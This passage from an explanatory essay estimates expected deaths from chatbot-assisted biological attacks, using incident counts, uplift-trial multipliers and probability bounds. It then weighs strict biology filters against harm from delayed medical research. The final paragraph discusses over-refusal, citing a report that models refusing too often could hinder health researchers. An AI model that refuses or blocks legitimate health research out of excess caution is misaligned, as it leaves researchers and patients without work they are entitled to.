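If the 70 deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's record occurred over two years and chatbots were responsible for all of them, which surely overstates their role, chatbots would have caused 35 deaths a year. The catastrophic risk would be larger, in expected deaths, if chatbots added more than about a 1 in 29,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people. Reasonable people could put that added chance above or below 1 in 29,000.

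We can't work out the chance of a biological attack killing a million people from history alone. RAND's researchers counted 36 biological attacks in 50 years, none of which came close to that toll. By the rule of thumb for tests that find no errors, 50 years without such an attack is compatible with a yearly chance as high as 3 in 50, or 6 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million years without one. Almost all of the 50 years also came before anyone had a capable chatbot.

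Uplift trials estimate a different part of the calculation, the factor m by which chatbots multiply the chance of an attack. If the yearly chance without chatbots is p, chatbots add p × (m − 1) to it. Even a perfect trial would leave p a guess. The Massachusetts laboratory trial's multiplier was about 1.4. If that applied to a whole attack that would kill a million people, and p were one in a million, chatbots would add 0.4 expected deaths a year. The trial's plausible range would give anything from 0.26 fewer deaths to 1.62 more. These figures are only illustrative, because it is a stretch to apply a result about growing cells to a mass murder.

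The critics rely on a guess too. Hadley calls existential scenarios very low in probability "on any honest reckoning" but gives no figure, and even a very low probability could be high enough to justify the effort. But those who make the expected-harm argument should also be wary of it, because anyone can use it to make almost any project look urgent by imagining a larger disaster whose probability nobody can check.

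The same uncertainty affects how strict the safeguards should be. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers. Suppose a strict biology filter delayed medical work enough to cause two deaths a year. If chatbots add a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people, even a perfect filter would do more harm than good, because it would save only one life a year on average. If the added yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, a filter that prevented a tenth of the danger would save an average of ten lives a year.
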